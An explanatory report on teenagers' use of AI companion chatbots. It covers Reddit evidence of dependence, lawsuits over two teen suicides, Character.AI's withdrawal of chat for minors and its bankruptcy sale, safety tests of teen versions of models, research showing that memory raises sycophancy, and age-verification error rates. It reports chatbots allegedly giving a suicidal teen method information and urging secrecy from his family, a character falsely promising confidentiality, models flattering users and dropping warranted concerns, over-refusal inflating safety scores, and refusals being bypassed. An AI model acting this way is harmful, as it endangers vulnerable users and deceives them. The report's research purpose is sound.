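Namvarpour and colleagues analysed what people who appeared to be teenagers had written about AI companions on Reddit. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 3,930, from which they took 17,053 quotations. How they chose these posts largely determines what we can learn from them.

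A keyword search first scored each post, adding points for signs of attachment combined with distress or social problems, or signs of overuse combined with attempts to recover. A language model then judged whether the writer was probably aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as mentions of teachers, exams and parents. A 19-year-old student living at home might mention many of the same things, and nobody verified any writer's age. Finally, a model selected quotations, with instructions to prioritize topics such as dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping.

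The researchers chose the 3,930 posts partly because they mentioned problems such as emotional dependence. A post saying only that a character had remembered the writer's birthday would probably have been left out. The researchers placed 844 of the posts in a group about emotional dependence, but we can't conclude from this that about a fifth of teenage users are dependent, and they say that their counts do not estimate how common these experiences are.

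The posts are more useful for learning what dependence is like, and they describe experiences the trials were unlikely to capture. One writer used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. That fits the definition of emotional dependence much better than a high questionnaire score does. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

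Some of the distress came from lost continuity. Users complained of characters that forgot them and of missing chats, and one copied conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another couldn't bear to wait for a service to return and built a replacement with an AI coding tool.

A stored history did not always preserve the relationship. After a model update changed a character's personality, one user felt that the character had died. Another wanted the character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. A third said that a copy on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. For these users, continuity depended on style as well as on remembered facts. Turning off memory would remove only part of that continuity, and a sudden change in style could cause much the same grief even with memory intact.

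The posts also describe benefits, even though the search favoured problems. One person tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the confidence to tell a boy they had a crush on him. Both learned something from the chatbot that was useful with other people.

In accounts like the one about the panic attack, the immediate cause seems fairly clear, because the distress followed the outage. It is much less clear why the writer relied so heavily on the chatbot. The reason could have been the chatbot's memory, its warmth, or an anxiety that began long before the writer started using it.

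Attachment could also be a cause of stored memory rather than a result of it. Attached users work hardest to preserve a shared past, by writing biographies for their characters, correcting mistakes and saving old chats. A study that found more stored history among dependent teenagers might therefore be measuring a result of their dependence. A parent's turning memory off may also work least well for the most attached teenagers, since they have the strongest reason to paste the old conversations back in.

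## Court cases and the withdrawal of companion chat

Lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers give far more detail about how each used a chatbot than any survey could, because their families have read the conversations. Such a case can show that a chatbot responded dangerously to a particular person, and sometimes how. But families sue when something has gone terribly wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often chatbots harm teenagers. Any service with millions of teenage users will also have some who are in crisis for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

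### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with the company's two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her account in its *Order* (2025) on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so everything in the summary is still an allegation.

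Garcia alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when its age rating was 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. Sewell's last messages were to the character he had written about in his journal.

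If this account is accurate, Sewell was emotionally dependent in the full sense, because the chatbot had displaced other parts of his life and he felt unable to do without it. It is much harder to tell how much the chatbot caused his low mood and how much his low mood drew him to it.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. In the *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, his parents allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it more than in anyone else. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

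### Memory and the other features

The table sets out what the two families allege about each feature.

| Feature | Garcia | The Raines |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Not in the judge's summary of the facts | ChatGPT stored intimate details, which fostered dependency |
| Relational style | Characters imitated human typing and hesitation, and many insisted they were real people | ChatGPT imitated empathy and validated whatever Adam felt |
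| Companionship | A character professed love for Sewell and asked him to be faithful | ChatGPT called itself Adam's friend and drew him away from his family |
| Content filters | The company failed to filter obscene material | OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide and self-harm |

Garcia (2025) did raise memory later, in written testimony to a US Senate committee, accusing companies of giving chatbots "a sophisticated memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". This is a general claim about design. To show that memory deepened Sewell's reliance, she would need examples of what a character remembered about him and how he responded.

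The Raines list memory first among the features they say OpenAI designed to create dependency. The list also includes human-like mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. Adam encountered all of these at once, so his case can't show the effect of memory alone.

The Raines quote one message that sounds as if it relied on stored memory. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of Adam that he let his brother see, whereas ChatGPT had "seen it all". But ChatGPT could have claimed this shared past without stored memory, either by drawing on earlier messages in the same chat or by producing the kind of thing a close friend might say.

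ChatGPT's memory expanded beyond short saved notes only on 10 April 2025, the day before Adam died. The allegation must therefore be mainly about those notes, and we can infer little from it about the more extensive memory that ChatGPT has now. OpenAI's records might show which replies used a saved note and whether Adam then wrote more or returned sooner. That would be much better evidence than the fact that memory was available.

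The length of a single chat may have mattered more than memory across chats. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said some of its safeguards might not work during longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Turning off persistent memory would not have fixed this, because a single chat can still grow long without it.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

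That increase followed the rule change, but Adam's condition was getting worse over the same months, so he might have used ChatGPT more anyway. The replies are stronger evidence. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT gave a suicidal 16-year-old information that it should have withheld. A working filter would have protected him regardless of how attached he was to the chatbot.

### What the courts have decided

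In the Garcia case, the defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred Garcia's claims, and that the law on defective products did not apply because Character.AI was not a product. In May 2025, the judge let much of the case go ahead. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

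Garcia argued that failing to check ages or filter obscene material was a design defect, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. On that view, a company might be liable for giving a 14-year-old the adult version, even if it wasn't liable for a particular sentence that a character generated. The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her case, but it did not find that the app's design had caused Sewell's death.

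No jury decided that question, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. We can infer little about cause from a settlement, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

The Raine case has moved more slowly. A California court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among several ChatGPT lawsuits that might be handled together. The order is procedural and does not settle whether the Raines' allegations are true.

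### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors could have provided better evidence about cause and effect than either lawsuit. The company removed the feature for a whole age group on a set date, regardless of how lonely or attached the teenagers were. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside event determines who gets something, much as a coin toss does in a trial.

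The company announced the change in late October 2025 and phased it in until open-ended chat ended on 25 November. It planned to lower the initial two-hour daily limit over those weeks, according to Fortune (2025), and also introduced a new system for checking ages.

In its place, Character.AI offered Stories, a form of interactive fiction in which users pick characters and a setting, then make choices that steer the plot. This keeps much of the entertainment, since teenagers can still have adventures with their favourite characters, but they can't easily confide in them about something like a quarrel with a friend.

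EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that minors could also still read their old chats. These might comfort a teenager attached to a character, or remind her daily of what she had lost. She could also paste them into another chatbot to recreate the character.

The ban removed the character's memory, its warm style and the conversation itself at the same time. Even a perfect study of the ban could not show whether turning off memory alone helps, because it would measure the effect of removing companion chat as a whole.

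### What teenagers did next

No published study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access, so we don't know how many stopped using companions, moved to another service or gave a false age. The available evidence is a few individual accounts and some observations of social media.

In some of the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users responded to age restrictions. One said that, as a minor, they could no longer use an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, rather than a complete ban. The researchers also report that users wanted time to adjust and something to use instead.

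One user, worried about hacking and losing their anonymity, left a service after it put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face. A company might count this person in its figures as a teenager who had successfully given up a companion, even though the age check drove them away.

The researchers quote nobody who felt relieved, but their search favoured posts about problems, and teenagers who were glad to have their evenings free again would have had less reason to post.

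Some teenagers probably kept chatting after the ban by claiming to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the service's age enforcement as weak and notes that users could easily sign up with a false age. It also reports anecdotally that young people still got access, citing the characters and funny conversations they shared on TikTok. But someone can post an old conversation after losing access, so these videos are weak evidence of what happened after the ban.

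### The study that would be needed

Research on other online bans offers a model. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) collects data on people's activity before and after moderators acted against online communities. When Reddit closed some communities, many members moved to Voat, a similar site, and rebuilt them there. Researchers could compare how people who kept the same username behaved on the two sites.

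A study of Character.AI would need to look beyond the service in the same way. If a girl stops using Character.AI and spends the same two hours a night with another companion, the ban hasn't reduced how much she relies on a chatbot. Matching usernames would miss anyone who picked a new name or stopped altogether, so researchers would also have to survey the teenagers.

The best comparison would be between users just under 18 and users just over it, who are alike in most ways except that only the younger group lost chat. Researchers could estimate the effect of the ban as

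effect = (A₁₇ − B₁₇) − (A₁₈ − B₁₈)

where B is a group's average before the ban and A is its average afterwards. Suppose that 17-year-olds' daily time with companions on all services fell from 60 minutes to 40, while 18-year-olds' time fell from 60 to 55. The estimated effect would be a fall of 15 minutes, because the other five would probably have happened anyway.

False ages would make the effect look smaller than it was. If only 60% of the 17-year-olds lost access, an average fall of 15 minutes across the group would mean an average fall of 25 minutes (15 ÷ 0.6) among those who did. This assumes the ban had no effect on the teenagers who kept access or on the 18-year-olds.

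As well as measuring time spent using chatbots, the researchers would need to ask about sleep, time with friends and attempts to cut down. They would need to do this in the first weeks, when distress is most likely, and again six months or a year later. Many of the 17-year-olds would have turned 18 by then, so the researchers could see whether those who regained access went back to a companion. The results would be less informative about 13-year-olds, who may react very differently.

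The main obstacle now is that it is too late to survey these teenagers before the ban. Another company planning a similar change could do better by surveying users first and then removing chat from randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart. Character.AI spread its withdrawal over about a month, so randomizing the timing would have added little delay.

### Bankruptcy and the stored chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put the service up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in court filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them. We therefore can't conclude that protecting minors bankrupted the company.

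The sale raised the question of who would get the users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company had linked each chat to a profile that included data such as the user's IP address and, for users it had flagged, a risk score.

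Some users may have believed that these conversations were confidential. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a character posing as a therapist that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." This was untrue because the company stored the chats.

The company argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). In late October, the US Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on privacy. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

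Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on 23 November. They pointed out that the company had told users in the same privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have ignored requests to delete data and passed the data on to others. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

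The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Users would therefore not know who ultimately controlled their conversations.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said on 2 December that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. The new owner would therefore receive the stored records that let adults continue their relationships with characters. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

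The company also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. This meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but the protection depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult, her chats would presumably transfer. The chats of someone who confided in a character at 17 and has since turned 18 might transfer too, because the promise covers only the accounts of people who are minors now.

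The announcement also does not explain what will happen to the minors' remaining data. Deleting it would protect them best, but it would also destroy the most complete record of how teenagers used the service before and after the ban.

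## Tests of how the models behave

A ban on romantic roleplay protects a teenager only if the model refuses when she asks for it. Researchers can check this without involving any teenagers by sending messages like a teenager's and judging the replies. They can use the same method to test how memory affects a chatbot's answers. Several recent studies suggest that memory makes some models more likely to tell users they are right.

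### Prompts, conversations and teenage accounts

In the simplest test, researchers send a model one message and grade its reply. They can repeat this thousands of times and put identical questions to different models, but they learn little about problems that emerge gradually over a conversation. To study those problems, they need a tester, or a second model playing a user, to keep the conversation going.

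Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If 1% of its replies are harmful, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation with 50 replies is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

How researchers reach the model also matters. Many use the developer interface (API), which is fast but leaves out some of the consumer product's filters, age settings and memory. Testers who open a teenage account get the same product as teenagers, but they usually have to type each message themselves, and they can't easily tell whether a bad reply was the fault of the model or of a filter that missed it.

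For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT before it had a teenage version. The report's case studies cover self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Particle News' *New report finds ChatGPT gave teens dangerous self-harm and eating disorder advice*, 53% of the prompts got a harmful response, and the researchers could easily get past refusals. They chose prompts on dangerous subjects, so an ordinary 13-year-old would get harmful replies much less often. The figure is mainly useful as a record of how ChatGPT behaved before OpenAI introduced age prediction.

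### Gemini's teenage version

Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) reports tests run from accounts registered to teenagers, which automatically get Google's version of Gemini for ages 13 to 17. Testers held long conversations on 13 mental health topics, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis. In some, the tester mentioned every symptom that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lists for a condition.

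Gemini gave helpful advice when a tester stated a problem plainly in a short message, but it did much worse when the symptoms came out one at a time. In one conversation, an imaginary student said over many messages that she hadn't slept for days, and Gemini responded appropriately. When she then said she was on top of the world and would ace her chemistry exam, Gemini missed the signs of a manic episode, praised her energy and started planning her revision.

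Another tester told Gemini that other people could hear their thoughts. Gemini correctly explained that this could be a delusion and advised them to see a professional. But when the tester replied that nothing was wrong, Gemini apologised and dropped the subject. Gemini had already recognised the symptom, so better knowledge of symptoms would not have fixed this.

Whether some of the responses are failures depends on what counts as good advice. The testers criticise Gemini for encouraging a student with ADHD symptoms to take a spontaneous gap year. A school counsellor might have liked the idea too, but a good one would also have asked about the symptoms.

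The companion restrictions worked much better. Gemini consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay and made clear that it was a computer. These rules are fairly easy to apply because the request itself shows that they are relevant. Recognising mania is harder because the model must connect a cheerful message with what the user said an hour earlier.

The content filters were less reliable. Common Sense Media found that Gemini sometimes blocked questions about drugs and at other times told users with teenage accounts how to get them. Gemini also gave information about dangerous household chemicals and medicines to users who had talked about hurting themselves earlier in the same chat. Common Sense Media blames Gemini's poor memory for this, but unless the chat was extremely long, the earlier message was probably still in the text the model received, so persistent memory would not have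 helped.

Gemini also gave 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same answers. The testers thought younger teenagers needed more protection on some topics and that older ones might be missing useful discussions.

Common Sense Media rated the product high risk and advised against anyone under 18 using it for emotional support. Its report shows that Google's protections could fail in serious ways in September 2025. The report describes individual conversations but doesn't give failure rates, and it doesn't compare the same conversations on an adult account, so we don't know how much safer the teenage version was.

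### OpenAI's tests for under-18s

OpenAI now publishes tests of its own rules for teenagers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model on 3 September, reports tests in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had not named emotional reliance among the areas it tested, so including it fills an important gap.

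OpenAI tested the models on difficult examples drawn from real conversations, with their under-18 protections on. GPT-6 Astra followed the rules for teenagers better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, also beat its predecessor in all six. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, beat its predecessor in five and did slightly worse on self-harm, though that difference was not statistically significant.

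The models improved on hard cases in these tests, but OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often a teenager will see a bad reply.

The way a company picks hard cases can also exaggerate its progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If the company tests both on 100 conversations that the old model failed, the new model will pass about 90, even though it is no better overall. OpenAI built its general safety tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, but it doesn't say whether it chose the teenage examples the same way.

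A model can also score well by refusing too much. OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals in general, but its six scores for under-18s measure only whether the model kept to the limits. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high scores for resisting attempts to get around its rules reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. The same tendency could raise Luna's scores for under-18s.

Other tests in the same system card are closer to the conversations that Gemini handled badly. In one set, only the conversation as a whole reveals that the user may be planning to hurt themselves or someone else. GPT-6 Astra did much better on these than earlier models. OpenAI also tested it with "safety context", a system that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. Such a system could help even when a teenager's chatbot has no persistent memory.

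The cheaper models improved less in longer exchanges. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna in difficult conversations about mental health with simulated users, and neither model's scores differed significantly from its predecessor's. These tests were not specifically about teenagers, but the results are a reason not to assume that better scores on the six teenage tests carry over to long conversations.

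Outside testing of ChatGPT for Teens has lagged behind its release. Torney and Radesky published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* for Common Sense Media on launch day, before they had been able to test the product, and promised a full assessment. After OpenAI added parental controls in 2025, the organisation had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support.

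Torney and Radesky noticed that teenagers can change ChatGPT's settings to make its style friendlier and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI forbids the model to encourage emotional dependence, but in Kirk and colleagues' experiment with adults, a warm style was the feature that most clearly increased sadness at parting. ChatGPT could follow every rule about claiming feelings and still become easier to get attached to when a teenager turns up its warmth. Torney and Radesky plan to examine whether it does.

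They also want to know how many families link their accounts, how quickly safety alerts reach parents, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. Outsiders can't learn this by chatting with the model, so OpenAI would have to publish the figures.

### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Suppose the girl who fell out with Jess posts one of Jess's secrets online in revenge, then asks in a new chat whether she was wrong. A chatbot with memory has a record of Jess sharing the girl's private messages, so it can say that her anger makes sense, but it should still tell her that posting the secret was wrong. If it only takes her side, memory has made its advice worse.

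In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory has this effect. They asked 38 American university students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then used a model to condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

Next, they gave five models ten requests for advice about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as whether the person had been wrong. They adapted the requests from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models received each request alone, after a student's conversations, or with a student's profile. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply suggested that the person had done anything wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of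 the time.

The researchers estimated the effect with a regression of the form

y = β × context + other terms

where y is 1 if the reply finds no fault with the user and 0 if it finds some, and context is 1 if the model received the profile or conversations and 0 if it didn't. β is therefore roughly the change in the share of sycophantic replies. The other terms allow for differences between the requests and between the students.

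| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Adding a profile raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies that found no fault from about 30% to roughly 75%. The increase was smaller for GPT 4.1 Mini, partly because it already agreed so often that its rate had little room to rise. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context, so memory does not inevitably make a model sycophantic.

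In three models, the profiles had larger effects than the conversations, even though the researchers had made the profiles from those conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information in it. If so, a company could reduce sycophancy by rewriting that instruction, without removing the memory. Jain and colleagues also found that long conversations with no information about the student raised agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points. Some of the apparent effect of knowing the user may therefore come from the extra text.

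The students were not minors, and the researchers couldn't test the memory systems in commercial products, which may choose and present facts differently. The requests also didn't describe the students' own problems. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a profile was not a good reason for the model to change its judgment of whether someone had behaved badly.

### When a chatbot uses memory too much

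Facts about a user can also distort answers to unrelated questions. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions drawn from long conversations involving 20 people. The questions test whether a chatbot brings up irrelevant memories, keeps giving similar answers to different questions, or agrees with the user too readily. The researchers tested six models both without memory and with four memory systems.

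Adding memory lowered overall scores by between 26.2% and 61.1%. This comparison is somewhat biased against memory, because a chatbot that knows nothing about a user can hardly mention irrelevant facts about her. The scores for sycophancy are more informative. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting users' factual mistakes fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. Gemini 2.5 Flash started higher on both measures and fell to between 56 and 67.

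Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the systems choose memories. The software usually inserted a memory even when the question had nothing to do with earlier conversations. The models then gave the inserted text more than twice as much attention per word as the question. If the girl asks for help with an essay about loyalty, the software might insert the line about Jess, and the chatbot might turn the essay into advice about her friend.

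Filtering or compressing the memories before giving them to the model reduced sycophancy only a little, and often made the chatbot worse at using relevant memories.

### Profiles compared with past conversations

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the effect of a profile from the effect of past conversation. For invented users, they wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim or an unfair view of a quarrel.

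Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement across 14 models by 6.97 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 29%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests that the match between the profile and the message matters.

Past conversation had a smaller effect than a profile. When the researchers inserted a long conversation containing personal material, inappropriate agreement rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even if the conversation belonged to someone else. An equally long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points, so length alone did not make these models more agreeable. In contrast, some of the models Jain and colleagues tested did become more agreeable after impersonal text.

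A profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the user's message. With the maths and science conversation in between, the rise above the no-context level was only 2.42 points. A profile may therefore do the most damage at the start of a new chat, which is also when persistent memory is most useful, because the user hasn't explained anything yet.

The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. When given no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A teenager who asks about a fight with her mother might get worse advice just because she adds "don't lecture me."

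The users in this test were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the rates they found don't apply to ordinary use. A real chatbot's memory of a user may also be incomplete or wrong. Comparing the two conditions is still useful because each model answered the same messages with and without the profile.

### What agreement could do to a teenager

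Memory could also harm minors through sycophancy, even if they aren't attached to the chatbot. A boy who asks for advice once a month could be worse off if the chatbot remembers that he finds school pointless and so approves of his plan to drop out. If Prinstein is right that teenagers learn from disagreement, they would also learn less from a chatbot that objects less often as it stores more about them.

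Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. If memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic, it could encourage dependence even when it has little direct effect on attachment.

But a bad answer harms a teenager only if she believes it and acts on it. She might ignore it or get better advice from her sister. The model tests measure only the reply. Kirk and colleagues followed adults for a month and found that memory had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. They did not look at the quality of people's decisions, so memory could still have made the advice worse without affecting how people felt.

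Even if sycophancy harms teenagers, turning memory off may not be the best remedy. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement in the Meta researchers' test ranged from 0.18% in the best model to 47.88% in the worst. That gap is more than twice the largest increase a profile caused, so a company would often do more by training a less sycophantic model, which would also help adults and need no age check.

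Researchers could test the teenage products directly and inexpensively by opening matching teenage accounts, giving them the same history, and turning memory off in half of them. They would then use each account to ask for advice in situations where the user was clearly wrong. They would need about 600 independent replies with memory on and 600 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in inappropriate agreement from 22% to 29%.

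Outside testers would have to repeat the test often. After the September results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update with its own section on under-18s, on 7 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A three-month outside assessment would have started with one model and ended after its successor was released. Scripts that testers can rerun on each new version would keep the results current, though testers would need to keep some private so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

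## How services establish age, and how often they are wrong

A service that sorts users by age can treat a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a wrongly restricted adult). Reducing one error usually increases the other, so we need both error rates to judge a method. For ChatGPT's age prediction, a press report gives the rate of missed minors, but there is no published figure for wrongly restricted adults.

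### Asking for a date of birth

Most services begin by asking for a date of birth. This requires little personal information and no camera or passport, and it excludes nobody who is old enough. But a minor can get the adult version just by entering an earlier year.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 parents and children, conducted about three months after the law took effect. Among the children aged 10 to 15 who still had accounts, 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over.

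A false birth date can also cause errors years later. A child who signs up at 10 and claims to be 13 will turn 18 in the company's records when she is 15. If the company relies on those records alone, it will remove her teenage protections three years early.

### Predicting age from how an account is used

Age prediction is meant to catch people who gave a false age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals its system may use: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how old it is. The system also considers the age the user gave. No single signal is decisive. For example, a maths teacher preparing lessons may discuss the same topics as her pupils. But together the signals can make one age group more likely than the other.

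The method doesn't require users to hand over anything new, and it works for people who have no identity documents. It reduces privacy, however, because the company analyses users' behaviour, including what they talk about, to infer an age they may not have wanted to reveal. Users can email OpenAI to object. They can also stop the predictions by verifying their age, if that option is available to them, but this means showing a selfie or an identity document to another company.

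The best-known error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's summary in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, says ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the 12% applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million minors as adults. Because both articles rely on one newspaper report, they don't independently confirm the figure. OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced the system, and says on its help page only that age prediction "is not perfect".

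The 12% figure is plausible but hard to interpret without knowing which accounts OpenAI tested. Minors who gave their real age are the easiest to test, but ChatGPT puts them in the teenage tier anyway. The system matters most for minors who claim to be adults, and it could miss far more than 12% of them. The ages of the missed minors also matter, because missing mostly 17-year-olds would be much less worrying than missing 13-year-olds. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has said it keeps refining the system, so the current rate may be lower.

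Even less is known about how often adults are mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and worried that proving their age would put their privacy at risk. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says YouTube's similar system has wrongly restricted "countless" adult accounts. These complaints show that the mistake happens, but not whether it affects 1% of adults or 10%.

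### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The user takes a selfie, and the model estimates their age. Unlike face recognition, this doesn't require identifying the person, and the company can delete the photograph as soon as it has the estimate.

The most detailed independent tests come from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran companies' algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. NIST keeps adding algorithms, and the results below come from its August 2025 update, which covered 33. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error,

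MAE = (1/n) Σ |estimated age − true age|

where n is the number of photographs. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the MAE ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Even the best algorithm would therefore often confuse a 17-year-old with a 19-year-old.

Companies deal with this by requiring an estimate well above the legal age. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more passes, and everyone else must prove their age another way. The table gives NIST's results for three algorithms at required estimates of 25 and 28. The figures for 17- and 20-year-olds are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

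| Algorithm and required estimate | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who pass | Adults aged 18 to 71 who need another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 25 | 1.9% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| Idemia, 28 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Yoti, 25 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.9% | 7.3% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu, 25 | 52.2% | 71.7% | 4.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu, 28 | 26.3% | 44.5% | 10.7% |

When the required age estimate was 25, Idemia's algorithm was the best of the 33 at keeping out 17-year-olds, and Hangzhuo AIlu's was the worst. The median algorithm let through 7.8% of them. But Idemia's algorithm at 25 and Yoti's at 28 gave nearly the same results, so a company could get similar protection from either by choosing a suitable threshold.

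Extra checks fall mostly on young adults. With the threshold for Yoti's algorithm set at 25, about three-quarters of 20-year-olds would need another check, compared with about 9% of adults overall. The overall figure gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so the share would be higher on a chatbot popular with students.

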